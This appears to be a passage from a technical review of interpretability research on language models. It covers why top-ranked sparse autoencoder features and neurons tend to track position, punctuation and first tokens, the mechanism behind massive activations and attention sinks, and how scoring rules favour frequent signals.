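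| Context-binding | one of the main ideas in the current text | over 75 percent of the changes caused by steering go the predicted way |
| Entropy-related | how uncertain the next-token prediction is | over 0.2 of the encoder vector's length lies in the ten directions with least effect on the logits |
| Alphabet | the first letter of the next token | at least 90 of the 100 tokens it most promotes, or most suppresses, start with the same character |
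| Principal-component | the direction of greatest variance (PC1) | cosine similarity with PC1 above 0.75 |

For the position test, the researchers ran 5,000 texts of 1,024 tokens through the model and measured how far the residual stream pointed along each feature's direction. They compared this with the distance from the beginning of the input, from the last full stop and from the last line break, using full stops and line breaks as proxies for the ends of sentences and paragraphs. When they inserted extra line breaks into a text, a feature that tracked paragraphs ignored them, so the feature is structural but doesn't simply detect the line-break token.

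The context-binding features are the hardest to label. They are active over long stretches of text, and the active member of a pair often switches when the subject changes. The same pair separated facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. To test whether the model uses these features, Sun and colleagues pushed its activations towards one member of a pair while it continued a text. A judge model then compared the continuation with passages on which each member had been active. The judge was undecided in only 2 to 5 percent of cases when the passages came from the same text. When they came from other texts, it was undecided in 53 to 80 percent of cases for the pairs with the most successful results. The features seem to follow an idea within a text but not the same idea in every text, although they might track some general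 property that nobody has described. In either case, a label drawn from a feature's strongest examples across many documents will be vague or wrong.

The entropy-related features point in directions that barely affect which tokens the model favours. Removing some of them changed how spread out the predictions were, and the effect shrank when the researchers froze the rescaling step before the output. This behaviour resembles that of the GPT-2 neuron that Gurnee and colleagues ranked fifteenth by weight size. Removing other features in the class had almost no effect.

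Only two of the six classes, position and part of speech, are structural, meaning that they track position or grammatical role. The entropy-related and alphabet features concern the model's output, so they fit poorly into a scheme based on what activates a feature. PC1 features are hard to interpret. Together, the tests account for less than half of the dense features, and some features pass more than one test. The features at the top of a frequency list are therefore largely non-semantic where they have been explained, but it would be wrong to call them mostly formatting features.

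### How the list changes from layer to layer

The classes appear at different depths. Features that track sentences and paragraphs are prominent before layer 10, while features that track position in the whole input occur throughout the model. Part-of-speech features are concentrated in the first five layers, where they cause brief jumps in the number of features just above the 10 percent threshold. Context-binding features appear in the middle layers. Dense alphabet features occur only in the last layer, where the 21 of them make up 20 percent of the dense features and entropy-related features make up another 40 percent.

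Sun and colleagues confirmed the shift without using the classes. They compared the subspaces spanned by features active on more than 20 percent of tokens for each pair of layers. Layers 0 to 4 had similar subspaces, and so did layers 10 to 22, but the two groups differed from each other and from the last few layers. The number of dense features stayed almost constant through the middle of the model and rose in the last two layers.

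A list sorted by frequency will therefore rank position and word class highest in an early layer, shifting topics in the middle layers, and first letters of upcoming words in the last layers. Two researchers using the same model and scoring rule can reach opposite conclusions about the skew because they chose different layers. Templeton and colleagues used a middle layer because they expected more abstract features there, so their lists may well be less structural than lists from the first or last layers of the same model. The evidence for the layer-by-layer pattern comes from one small model and one family of SAEs. The evidence for the opposite pairs is broader, since they also appeared in GPT-2 and in SAEs of another design.

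### A different SAE for the same model

Dense features show that some of the skew comes from the model, but the SAE's training also matters. Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025) argue in *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* that the usual training objective leads to features such as one in Gemma 2 2B labelled "the phrase 'The' at the start of sentences" because it treats each token separately. They reasoned that a topic usually lasts for many tokens while grammar changes from one token to the next, so they also trained a fifth of their SAE's features to have similar activations on neighbouring tokens of one text and different activations across texts. The other features are free to represent whatever remains.

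Researchers compared a temporal SAE with a more conventional one on a sequence that joined passages from Newton's *Principia*, a genetics question and the Bhagavad Gita, and plotted the most active features over the whole sequence. The conventional SAE's top features were active in all three passages, and their activations fluctuated from token to token. The temporal SAE's top features changed at the boundaries between passages, and one labeled "Worship and spiritual practices" was active during the Gita.

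The plot shows only one spliced text, which could be a lucky choice. But Bhalla and colleagues also trained simple classifiers on the features to predict the subject of an exam question, which question a token came from, and the token's part of speech. The temporal SAE did much better than the conventional ones on the first two tasks and about as well on the third. The model and layer were the same, so the activations must have contained the information about subjects, but the conventional SAEs made it harder to extract from a few features.

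### A census of whole dictionaries

All the lists so far contain only the top of some ranking, so they don't show how common semantic features are in the whole dictionary. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) estimated this with random samples in *Beyond Token Scale*. They trained several SAEs, each with 65,536 features, on layer 21 of Qwen3.5-9B-Base, using the same billion tokens of text. Two of them, a standard design called BatchTopK and the temporal design, read one token at a time. The others read the average activation over a chunk of 32 to 512 tokens. Mean-Chunk rebuilds that average. Cross-Chunk predicts the average of a neighbouring chunk from the same document, which makes exact wording less useful. A third design combines the two tasks.

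They drew 1,000 features at random from each dictionary. For each feature, a language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, received ten passages from different documents on which the feature was strongly active. It did not know which SAE the feature came from or how strong the activations were. It had to choose one of three levels:

- **Level 0:** no reusable rule covers at least six of the passages.
- **Level 1:** a surface rule alone explains at least eight. Surface rules include exact words, fixed phrases, named entities, standard boilerplate, punctuation, markup and local syntax.
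- **Level 2:** one semantic or functional concept is the best explanation for at least six.

A feature passed only if it reached level 2 and the judge also answered that no single surface rule was enough to explain the pattern. The passages could contain related words, as long as those words did not explain the whole pattern.

In the BatchTopK dictionary 17.2 percent of the features passed, compared with 16.8 percent in the temporal one and 34.8 percent in Mean-Chunk. With 1,000 features per dictionary, chance variation in the sample is about two or three percentage points either way, too little to explain the gap. Three further versions of the combined design, which gave different weights to its two tasks, reached between 29.5 and 34.4 percent. Some increase was to be expected because averaging over a chunk smooths out much of what is specific to single tokens, but about two thirds of the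 Mean-Chunk features still failed.

The result for the temporal SAE seems to contradict Bhalla and colleagues, whose top features followed the subject of the text. But the two studies used different models and selected features differently. A random sample gives every feature the same weight, while a list sorted by activity ranks features higher if they stay on for many tokens. The temporal design could therefore move semantic features up the list without making them more common in the dictionary.

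Activity is also very unevenly distributed. Wang and colleagues add up each live feature's activations, divide by the total to get its share $p_i$, and compute

$$U = \frac{\exp\left(-\sum_i p_i \log p_i\right)}{N}$$

where $N$ is the number of live features in the sample. The result is 1 if all features are equally active and close to 0 if a few account for nearly everything. It was 32.5 percent for Cross-Chunk and less than a fifth of that for BatchTopK. A ranking of the BatchTopK features by mean activation would thus be dominated by a small, unusually active group, and the 17.2 percent says little about what that group contains.

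### What the judge can establish

The blind comparison is the most reliable part of the census. One judge applied the same rules to every dictionary with the features' sources hidden, so its preferences should affect all the SAEs similarly. The lack of activation values may have affected them differently, because the judge had to infer from the passages what each feature responded to. This is probably easier for a feature that describes a whole chunk than for one that is active on a single word.

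The absolute percentages are less certain. The 83 percent of BatchTopK features that failed do not all track words and formatting, because level 0 also includes features with no common pattern. The rules are also stricter than many readers would expect, since named entities count as surface patterns. The Golden Gate Bridge feature could fail if most of its ten passages contained the name, even though Templeton and colleagues found that it was also active on images.

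The judge can't tell from ten active passages whether a feature is also active on unrelated text, or whether it stays inactive when the concept is expressed in other words. A feature for the word "wait" might pass as a feature for changing one's mind if all ten passages happened to describe a change of plan. Wang and colleagues also tested labels on inactive passages, but in a separate evaluation that did not affect the census. Reading passages also can't show whether the model uses a feature.

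### When a feature is a neuron

The neuron lists from the LSTM and GPT-2 studies and the SAE feature lists show the same skew, but they are not fully independent evidence when the features come from transcoders, a close relative of the SAE. An SAE reconstructs the activations it receives, while a transcoder takes an MLP's input and predicts its output. Both do this by adding up a few directions from a large set. Researchers use transcoders to trace how a model computes something because a transcoder can replace the MLP.

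Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, examined 13 openly available transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. They call a feature a neuron feature if it reads from and writes to nearly the same directions as one MLP neuron, with a cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7 for each direction. The threshold differs between transcoders, but in most of them these features form a visibly separate cluster.

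In the late layers of the Gemma 3 models, the share of neuron features in the dictionary rises from 5.9 percent in the smallest model to 37.1 percent in the largest. Their share of all activations is much higher, rising from 57.9 to 82.8 percent, because neuron features are active on average more than ten times as often as other features. In the second half of the network, the top of a transcoder list sorted by frequency will therefore consist largely of features that are effectively neurons. Neuron features are scarce in the early layers.

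Many of the features that recur when a transcoder is retrained are also neuron features. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random starting values. When each transcoder had about 32,000 features, about 9,800 features in one had a close match in the other, and 7,600 of those were neuron features. With a million features, 22,000 had a match, and 10,500 of those were neuron features. Ranking features by recurrence, as Bau and colleagues did for neurons, would therefore put many neuron features near the top.

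Some of the overlap involves structural features. Earlier research on Claude 3.5 Haiku had found features that are most active a certain number of characters into a line and help the model predict where the line will break. Shabalin and Piotrowski found eight clear examples in one layer of Gemma 3 4B, and seven of them followed the activity of a single neuron. If a neuron list and a transcoder list for that layer both have line-position units near the top, the two results are the same finding. The transcoders did add detectors for particular two-word phrases, which are much closer to token-identity features than to features for ideas. In a test of 1,500 such phrases, the best transcoder feature was most active on the right phrase 75.6 percent of the time, while the best neuron almost never was.

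SAEs trained on the residual stream may overlap less with neurons. Templeton and colleagues compared a random subset of the features in their smallest SAE with every neuron in the preceding layers. For 82 percent of these features, the most correlated neuron had a correlation of 0.3 or less. But the comparison gave rare and frequent features equal weight. In the transcoders, the features that match neurons are a minority of the dictionary but account for most of the activity. The other 18 percent of features here could also account for most of the activity, and the overlap would then be greatest at the top of a list ranked by frequency.

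## Why do first tokens and delimiters produce such large activations?

Units that respond to the start of a text often rank near the top of lists such as Templeton and colleagues' list for one prompt and the list of GPT-2 neurons with the largest weights. In most transformers, the residual stream is far larger at the first token than elsewhere, and in some models it is also very large at a few full stops or line breaks. These large values have little to do with what the tokens mean, but they give units that respond to these tokens an advantage in any ranking based on size.

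### Four values out of 40,000

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, gave short sentences to Llama 2 7B, a Meta model whose residual stream has 4,096 dimensions. In a middle layer, at most four of about 40,000 values were extreme. The largest was about 2,600, while the median was 0.2. They called a value a massive activation if, roughly, it exceeded 100 and was at least about 1,000 times the median. In this model, massive activations occurred only in dimensions 1415 and 2533, and only on the first token and the first full stop or line break.

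The affected tokens differ between models. In Llama 2 13B and GPT-2, only the first token has massive activations. In Mixtral 8x7B, delimiters and some words with little meaning, such as "and" and "of", have them too. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) reports them on the first token and the first full stop of a test sentence in newer models that replace many of their standard attention layers with linear attention, which takes less computation.

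When Sun, Chen and colleagues set the four values in Llama 2 7B to zero, the model's average accuracy on five question-answering and reasoning tests fell from 69 to 37 percent. But replacing the values with their averages over 100 other texts changed almost nothing. The model therefore depends on these values, even though they carry almost no information about the text it is processing.

### Early blocks add them and late blocks cancel them

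*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of the mechanism. It counts the attention and MLP parts of each layer as separate blocks, so Llama 2 7B has 64. Block 4, the MLP of the second layer, adds the extreme values to the residual stream. Later blocks typically add values a hundred to a thousand times smaller in the affected dimensions, so the extreme values persist until block 62, the MLP of the second-to-last layer, adds values of about the same size with the opposite sign. A researcher who ranks units in a middle layer will therefore find massive activations that are absent from the first and last layers.

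### How the amplifier works

In Llama models, an MLP takes a normalised vector $h$ and computes

$$y = W_{\text{down}}\bigl(\mathrm{SiLU}(W_{\text{gate}}h)\odot (W_{\text{up}}h)\bigr)$$

where $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The function $\mathrm{SiLU}(z) = z/(1+e^{-z})$ leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and maps large negative ones to nearly zero. For tokens with massive activations in Llama 2 7B, Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that SiLU changed its input very little, so they left it out of the approximation. Each neuron $i$ then multiplies two projections of the same input, and dimension $k$ of the output is a weighted sum of these products:

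$$y_k \approx \sum_i w_{ki}\,(g_i\cdot h)(u_i\cdot h) = h^\top S_k h$$

Here $g_i$ and $u_i$ are the neuron's two sets of input weights, $w_{ki}$ is its output weight, and $S_k$ is a symmetric matrix that depends only on the weights. In the dimensions with massive activations, one eigenvalue $\lambda_k$ of this matrix is far larger than all the others. If $s$ is the matching eigenvector, with length one, the sum reduces to

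$$y_k \approx \lambda_k (s\cdot h)^2 = \lambda_k \|h\|^2\cos^2\theta$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between $h$ and $s$. Normalisation gives all inputs the same length, leaving the angle to determine the output. An input with a cosine of 0.5 produces $0.25\,\lambda_k\|h\|^2$, and one with a cosine of 0.02 produces $0.0004\,\lambda_k\|h\|^2$. The first output is 625 times the second, whereas without the square it would be only 25 times as large. A cosine near 0.02 is what one would expect for an unrelated vector, because two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.016.

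The affected dimensions have nearly the same $s$, so they become extreme on the same tokens and in nearly fixed proportions. In the 2024 measurements, the two largest values in Llama 2 7B averaged about 2,557 and −1,507, and each varied by only 5 or 6 percent between texts.

However, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, checked six models and found that leaving out SiLU is a reasonable approximation only in Llama 2 7B. They derive the square differently. In each model, one dimension of the MLP's input has a value $x$ of unusually large magnitude on the first token (negative in some models). If the magnitude is large enough, a neuron's two projections are roughly $a_i x$ and $b_i x$, where $a_i$ and $b_i$ are its weights for that dimension. SiLU passes the first projection if it is positive and blocks it if it is negative. The neuron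 therefore contributes either about $a_i b_i x^2$ or almost nothing, and the output still grows with the square of $x$.

To test this, Mao and colleagues fed random inputs to the MLP in Llama 3.2 1B. Massive activations appeared when they put the largest value in the special dimension, but not when they put it in either of two others. With real text, other parts of the input probably help too. When they set the special dimension to zero, which is close to the dimension's usual value on ordinary tokens, the next layer's attention to the first token stayed near 89 percent. It dropped only when they made the value strongly negative, and then to about 46 percent.

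Mao and colleagues traced this output in Llama 2 7B mainly to two neurons, 7890 and 10411. *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) had already singled out neuron 7890 for its exceptionally large weights, and found that it was strongly active on the first token and hardly at all on later ones. It would rank near the top of its layer by weight size or maximum activation, much like the start-of-sequence neurons in GPT-2.

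### Why the first token triggers it

Each attention layer has several heads. For every token, a head assigns weights $p_i$, which sum to one, to that token and the ones before it. The head computes a vector $v_i$, called a value, from each of these tokens and adds the weighted average of the values. The first token has nothing before it, so its weight is always one. For that token, the attention block therefore multiplies the input by the same matrix in every prompt. Sun, Canziani and colleagues argue that this matrix moves first tokens towards $s$.

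In seven Llama and Qwen models, between 98.4 and 99.9 percent of the tokens in the vocabulary produced massive activations when placed at the start of the input, but they rarely did so in later positions. Most of the tokens that didn't produce them at the start were rare characters from scripts with little training text.

Later tokens differ because attention averages their values with those of other tokens. Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Position Zero Special?*, model this with values of length one, any two of which have an expected dot product of $\alpha^2$. The expected squared length of the average is then

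$$\alpha^2 + (1-\alpha^2)\sum_i p_i^2$$

For the first token this is always 1. With $\alpha^2 = 0.25$ and attention spread evenly over ten tokens, it is 0.325. The measured difference is smaller. In the first layer of Llama 3.1 8B, the length of the attention output falls from 0.87 at the first token to 0.59 at position 64. The MLPs of the first two layers make this difference very large.

Li and colleagues prevented a token at position 10 in Llama 2 7B from attending to anything before it, and later tokens then gave it the heavy attention that normally goes to the first token. They got the same result by exaggerating how far the token's attention output differed from the average output, but not by making the output vector longer. These experiments are good evidence that the effect comes from a lack of mixing with other tokens. This lack of mixing may also explain why long runs of one repeated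 word can produce massive activations, since averaging identical vectors leaves them unchanged.

Training still has to align the fixed matrix with $s$, and it doesn't do so in every model. Peng and colleagues removed the start-of-sequence marker and measured how often a head gave the first remaining token more than 30 percent of its attention. That frequency fell only from 94 to 89 percent in Llama 3.1 8B, but from 87 to 2 percent in Mistral 7B. They attribute Mistral's larger drop to training with a sliding window, which hides the beginning of a long text from later tokens. Mistral seems to have learned to recognise the marker instead of the position.

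### How a full stop can behave like a first token

A full stop or line break usually has a lot of text before it. According to Sun, Canziani and colleagues, the delimiter's initial vector happens to line up with scaling factors that the model learns for normalisation, so it is unusually large after that step. The delimiter then attends mostly to itself in several early-layer heads, so its attention output is close to what it would be if nothing came before it, and the fixed matrix again steers that output towards $s$.

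The masking experiment by Li and colleagues supports the last part of this explanation, but there is less direct evidence for the earlier steps. It is also unclear why only the first full stop or line break in Llama 2 7B has massive activations. Sun, Chen and colleagues had suggested that training might favour the first token because every later token can attend to it, and delimiters because little meaning is lost if the model overwrites their vectors with a constant.

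In some models, more tokens develop very large activations in the middle layers. *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (Wong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) examined reasoning texts in 11 model families and found these tokens mainly in the Qwen models and their relatives. In DeepSeek-14B, two chat-template tokens at the start behaved like the first token from the early layers on. Later tokens, such as those at positions 1,120 and 2,768, had ordinary activations until layer 22, where an MLP made the activations very large and turned them in the same direction. These later tokens typically carried little meaning and received less attention than the first token.

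### How normalisation turns them into attention sinks

Before each attention block, the model rescales every token's vector to the same length:

$$\tilde{h} = \sqrt{d}\,\frac{h}{\|h\|}$$

where $d$ is the number of dimensions. Take a vector from Llama 2 7B with the average extreme values, 2,557 and −1,507, and about 0.2 everywhere else. Its length is about 2,970, almost all of it from the two extreme values. After rescaling, and before the model applies its learned scaling factors, these become about 55 and −32, while the others shrink to about 0.004. What distinguished this token from others was mostly in those small values, so a first token "Summer" and a full stop now look almost the same to the attention block.

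An attention head determines how much attention to give a token by comparing a key computed from that token with a query computed from the current token. Tokens with nearly the same normalised vector have nearly the same key, which hardly changes from prompt to prompt. In many heads, most queries match this key better than they match the keys of ordinary tokens, so tokens with this key become attention sinks, which receive a lot of attention regardless of their meaning.

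A head's attention weights must sum to one, so they can't all be zero. A sink receives the attention that isn't needed elsewhere. Wong and colleagues found that sinks have unusually small value vectors, so attending to one adds little to the current token. Sun, Chen and colleagues found that this addition is nearly the same for every token, like a constant built into the layer.

Sun, Canziani and colleagues think attention sinks help heads concentrate on nearby words, since attention given to the sink doesn't go to distant text. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) describes another possible benefit. If tokens mix too much over many layers, their vectors become alike, and sinks may slow this down. Some punctuation sinks probably do more than absorb attention, since they often gather information from the preceding text (*Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers*,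 2026).

### Training models without them

If language required massive activations or attention sinks, a model trained without them should predict text less well. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained a Llama-style model with 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, then trained variants that each differed from it in one way. In the table, lower perplexity means better prediction, and the sink ratio is the share of attention heads in which some token in the first half of a 64-token text receives more than 30 percent of the attention on average.

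| Model | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Extra normalisation after each block | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| Same, but normalising only queries and keys on input | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
| DynamicTanh instead of normalisation | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| Gate on each channel of the attention output | 10.0 | 4.5% | 202 |
| Training loss only at positions 1,024 to 4,096 | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |

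The models in the second, third and fourth rows lost most or nearly all of their extreme values but kept their sinks. DynamicTanh squashes each dimension separately, so one huge value can't shrink the others. The model that used it still had a sink at the first token, but produced it by some other means. In the last row, sinks became much rarer while the largest value grew tenfold. That sink ratio may be misleading, because it was measured on 64-token texts and this model was never trained to make predictions so early in a text. Even without that row, sinks clearly don't require massive activations.

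Multiplying the attention output by gate values computed from the current token lets the model reduce a head's output directly. Gates that ignored the token, or used only its position, left the sink ratio above 40 percent. This suggests that sinks normally serve as a gate that responds to the text.

Other teams also suppressed massive activations with gates, but the effect on sinks varied. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) reports that the largest activation was 17,536 in a model without a gate and 378 in the gated version. Attention was also less concentrated in the gated version of Pythia-410M, one of the two small models the paper tested. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) found that a gate halved the average largest activation, but attention to sinks fell by only 17 percent, no more than the variation between training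 runs. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* reports that the first token can still receive substantial attention in DeepSeek-V4, even though the model has a learned parameter that provides a built-in sink.

Li and colleagues tried to remove the difference between first and later tokens by normalising each head's output. In models with 152 million parameters, this suppressed both phenomena and slightly lowered the average prediction error over four training runs. Peng and colleagues instead improved training by helping the model form a sink at the first token earlier, and their results were comparable to those of gated attention. These findings are compatible if models benefit from a reliable way to reduce a head's output, whether through a sink or a gate.

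Large values can form without the amplifier. When Sun, Canziani and colleagues replaced the MLPs with single linear layers or with more attention, the largest values were still 688 and 637, although prediction was worse. These values built up over several layers instead of appearing in one step. The amplifier therefore explains why massive activations are so large and appear so suddenly in standard models, and normalisation accounts for their usefulness.

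The experiments at 7 billion parameters are small by current standards, and perplexity may miss some losses in performance. But they make it likely that massive activations result from ordinary design choices and aren't necessary for modeling language. This is consistent with the 2024 result that Llama 2 7B collapsed without them, since a trained model depends on the constants it learned, even though a model with a different design could have learned to do without them.

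### Which top-ranked units this explains

Massive activations explain why units rank high if they respond to the first token or to the few delimiters and other tokens that share its direction. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) shows that these activations can also distort rankings of SAE features by making the first principal component account for most of the variance.

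Massive activations don't explain most neurons and features for punctuation. Only the first token has massive activations in GPT-2, yet Gurnee and colleagues also found neurons in that model for commas, plurals, verb forms and single words. The translation encoders of 2018 were LSTMs, without the transformer layers described here, but their top neurons also tracked position, word identity and punctuation. The mechanism also doesn't explain dense SAE features that track distance from the start of a sentence or paragraph, since these change gradually over many ordinary tokens.

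## Why do scoring rules reward frequent and simple signals?

Units that respond to commas or word positions can rank high without massive activations, partly because of how researchers measure them. Many scores favour units that reach large values or are active often. These scores also rate one unit at a time, so they favour a signal held by a single unit over one that many units share. Some lists rank units by how well a written label predicts their activity, which favours units with simple triggers.

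### An invented example

In an invented example, a researcher compares two units on texts that contain some concept and an equal number that don't, each 100 tokens long. The line-break unit has an activation of 40 on every line break. Every text has at least one line break, and line breaks make up 12 percent of the tokens in the concept texts and 10 percent in the others, so the unit is just above the threshold at which Sun and colleagues call an SAE feature dense. The concept unit has an activation of 10 on exactly two tokens in every concept text and is never active elsewhere.

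| Rule | Line-break unit | Concept unit |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum activation | 40 | 10 |
| Mean over the concept texts | 4.8 | 0.2 |
| Difference in means | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Difference in means, divided by the unit's maximum | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| AUROC, each text scored by its highest activation | 0.5 | 1.0 |

The line-break unit scores higher under the first three rules, although it is almost as active in texts without the concept. Its maximum activation is higher only because its activations are on a larger scale. Its mean activation is 24 times as high because it is active six times as often and its activations are four times as large. Subtracting the mean activation on texts without the concept removes the effect of frequency, since the share of tokens on which each unit is active is two percentage points higher in texts with the concept. The line-break unit still scores four times as high because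 of its larger scale, and dividing by each unit's maximum activation removes that difference.

A tie still underrates the concept unit, which has no false positives. AUROC computed on each text's highest activation gives the concept unit a perfect score. The line-break unit does no better than chance because its highest activation is 40 in every text.

But AUROC helps only if the researcher chooses a suitable way to combine token activations into a score for each text. If every concept text has 12 line breaks and every other text has 10, scoring each text by its mean activation gives both units an AUROC of 1.0. The line-break unit does separate the two sets, so the researcher can't tell from its AUROC that it is unrelated to the concept.

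Real counts vary more than this. Suppose each token independently has a 12 percent chance of being a line break in one set of texts and a 10 percent chance in the other, and the concept unit has a 2 percent chance of being active on each token of a concept text. Scoring by the mean gives an AUROC of about 0.67 for the line-break unit and 0.93 for the concept unit. Cohen's d, computed from the same means, is about 0.64 and 2.0. The concept unit scores much higher under both rules because the number of line breaks now varies a lot within each set. Rules that account for this variation therefore work best on varied text and protect less against formatting units when all the texts follow a template.

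### Scale

Raw activations of different units are not always comparable. Doubling the input weights and bias of a ReLU neuron and halving its output weights doubles the neuron's activation without changing the model's behavior. An SAE feature can be rescaled in the same way if training doesn't fix the length of its decoder direction. Templeton and colleagues avoid the problem by multiplying each activation by that length, so a larger value means the feature adds a longer vector to the reconstruction.

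After this correction, a feature's scale measures how much of the model's activation vector the feature accounts for, but it doesn't show what the feature tracks. The massive activations on first tokens are the extreme case, because they account for almost the whole vector but carry almost no information about the text.

### Frequency

A rule can also reward frequency explicitly. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026), a study of models that control robots, multiplies each feature's Cohen's d by how often the feature is active. This is partly reasonable because a feature that is rarely active can rarely affect what the model does. But if we multiply the values of d from the text means above by each unit's share of all tokens, the line-break unit scores 0.07 and the concept unit 0.02, which reverses their ranking by d alone. The study, however, computes d from the highest activation in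 each robot episode. Computed that way, the line-break unit's d would be close to zero, so multiplying it by the unit's frequency would still give a low score.

Filters can remove rare concepts before any scoring starts. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) keeps only features with at least 15 activating texts in a sample of 2 million tokens, and drops those that often fail to activate on shortened versions of their own example texts. Together, the two filters remove an average of 35 percent of features in the smaller SAEs and 79 percent in SAEs with a million features. Such filters are reasonable, since two examples are too few to label a feature, but according to the paper they may bias its results toward simpler features.

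One way to reduce the effect of frequency is to ignore how many tokens a feature is active on. *Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs* (2026) takes a feature's highest activation in each text and compares how often texts in each of the two sets activate the feature at all. In the example with fixed counts, the line-break unit scores 0 because it is active in every text, while the concept unit scores 1. The method also discards features that are too rarely active in both sets.

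Another way is to give common features less weight. Yang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching*, borrow a rule from text search. If feature $i$ is active on $n_i$ of $N$ items, they multiply its activation by

$$w_i = \max\left\{0,\ \log\frac{N}{1+n_i}\right\}$$

In the invented example of 1,000 texts, half of which are about the concept, the line-break unit gets a weight of zero and the concept unit gets a weight of about 0.69.

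They tested the rule by matching items across different systems, such as one mathematical statement in two proof languages or one category in two databases. For each item, they averaged the SAE features over its tokens and looked for the candidate with the most similar features. The table gives some of their results for Gemma 2 9B as mean reciprocal rank, where a correct match counts as 1 if it ranks first, 1/2 if second, and so on. The second column uses the model's own activation vectors. The last column replaces the SAE's learned directions with random ones.

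| Task | No SAE | SAE, unweighted | SAE, weighted | Random directions, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lean to Metamath (proof languages) | 0.210 | 0.095 | 0.661 | 0.146 |
| YAGO to Wikidata (databases) | 0.860 | 0.872 | 0.962 | 0.797 |
| Russian to English terms | 0.644 | 0.252 | 0.765 | 0.542 |
| Mouse to human anatomy | 0.812 | 0.801 | 0.886 | 0.788 |

The unweighted features did worse than the plain activation vectors in 15 of 18 comparisons and hardly better in the other three. Weighted features beat the plain vectors on every task in this model. For a database category called "trainstation", the plain vectors ranked a category of car engines first and the correct one fifth. With weighted features, two features for railroads and stations accounted for 93 percent of the similarity to the correct category.

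This is good evidence that common features obscure informative ones when every feature counts equally. It doesn't show that the same weights would improve a discovery list. Random directions with the same weights did worse than the plain vectors on every task, so rarity isn't useful by itself. In a list of single units, a rarity weight would also raise the rank of units that are active on a few texts by chance.

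### One unit or thirty

The invented concept has a unit to itself, but many real concepts don't. Suppose that thirty units each carry an equal share of a signal, with independent noise. For the best weighted sum of such units, Cohen's d is

$$d_{\text{total}} = \sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{30} d_i^2}$$

If the thirty units together are as informative as the concept unit, with a combined d of 2.0, each has a d of only $2.0/\sqrt{30}$, or about 0.37. A list that scores units one at a time would rank each of them below the line-break unit, which has a d of 0.64, even though a classifier that uses all thirty could recover as much information about the concept as before.

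Dalvi and colleagues found this difference between nouns and sentence ends in the models they studied. SAEs can also spread a concept out by splitting it into more specific features. In the SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet, a single "San Francisco" feature in the smallest SAE became two features in the middle one and eleven more specific ones in the largest. Suppose a concept splits into thirty topics, each text about the concept covers one topic, and each feature is active only on its own topic. Every feature is then perfectly precise, but its AUROC for the whole concept is about 0.52, barely above chance. Structural features could split too, so a larger SAE won't necessarily make the skew worse. But a broad concept may be easier to find in a small SAE than in a large one.

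Researchers can allow for this by selecting groups of features. *MAxBench* (2026) scores every feature by how well it separates texts with and without a concept, then tries different numbers of top features per concept. But it still selects features by their individual scores, so the thirty weak units could again rank below a line-break feature and be left out.

### What SAE training adds

This applies to both neurons and SAE features. For SAEs, scale and frequency also affect which features are learned in training. If the directions for the line break and the concept are at right angles, leaving either one out of the SAE increases the average squared error by its squared activation times the share of tokens on which it is active. Over all the texts in the example, that increase is $0.11 \times 40^2 = 176$ for the line break and $0.01 \times 10^2 = 1$ for the concept, so an SAE with room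 for only one would learn the line break.

Dooms and Wilhelm (2025), in *Tokenized SAEs*, argue that real training text has the same imbalance. Some short sequences of tokens occur more than a million times as often as a typical one, so errors on them dominate the training loss. The current token also accounts for much of the activation vector, even in deep layers. Dooms and Wilhelm compared the vector at the end of a prompt with the vectors that individual tokens produce on their own. In every layer and model they checked, the closest match was the prompt's last token in more than 20 percent of cases, counting variants in spelling or spacing as the same token.

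In a public set of SAEs for GPT-2 small, an estimated 35 to 45 percent of features mainly reconstruct common single tokens, and an estimated almost 70 percent reconstruct common pairs. Feeding the model one token at a time activated 76 percent of the features in layer 8. Features that did not respond to any of the 212,000 most common sequences of up to six tokens had more interesting meanings.

A feature that a single token can activate may respond to other things too. When Dooms and Wilhelm used the single-token results to predict which tokens activate each of these features, they got the strongest token right for only 39 percent of the features and at least one token right for 66 percent. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, use a much stricter definition. Of the 20 tokens that activate a feature most strongly, at least 60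 percent must be forms of one complete word, and the second-highest activation must be at least 30 percent lower than the highest.

Only 364 of about 295,000 features in the same public set meet this definition. Of these, 331 are in the first layer and one is in layer 8. The paper gives the share as 1.48 percent because it divides the count from all 12 layers by the number of features in one layer. In the same set, 7,171 features, or about 2.4 percent, meet a looser definition that also allows fragments of words.

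The share of token-identity features in layer 8 therefore depends almost entirely on the definition. The true share is presumably well below 76 percent, but well above the one feature that the strict rule counts, since that rule excludes word fragments and probably most punctuation. Dooms and Wilhelm also labelled the first 21 features of that layer by hand and judged more than half of them uninteresting, including features for "Pier", "in", "recipe" and "told". The sample is small, but it didn't depend on any score.

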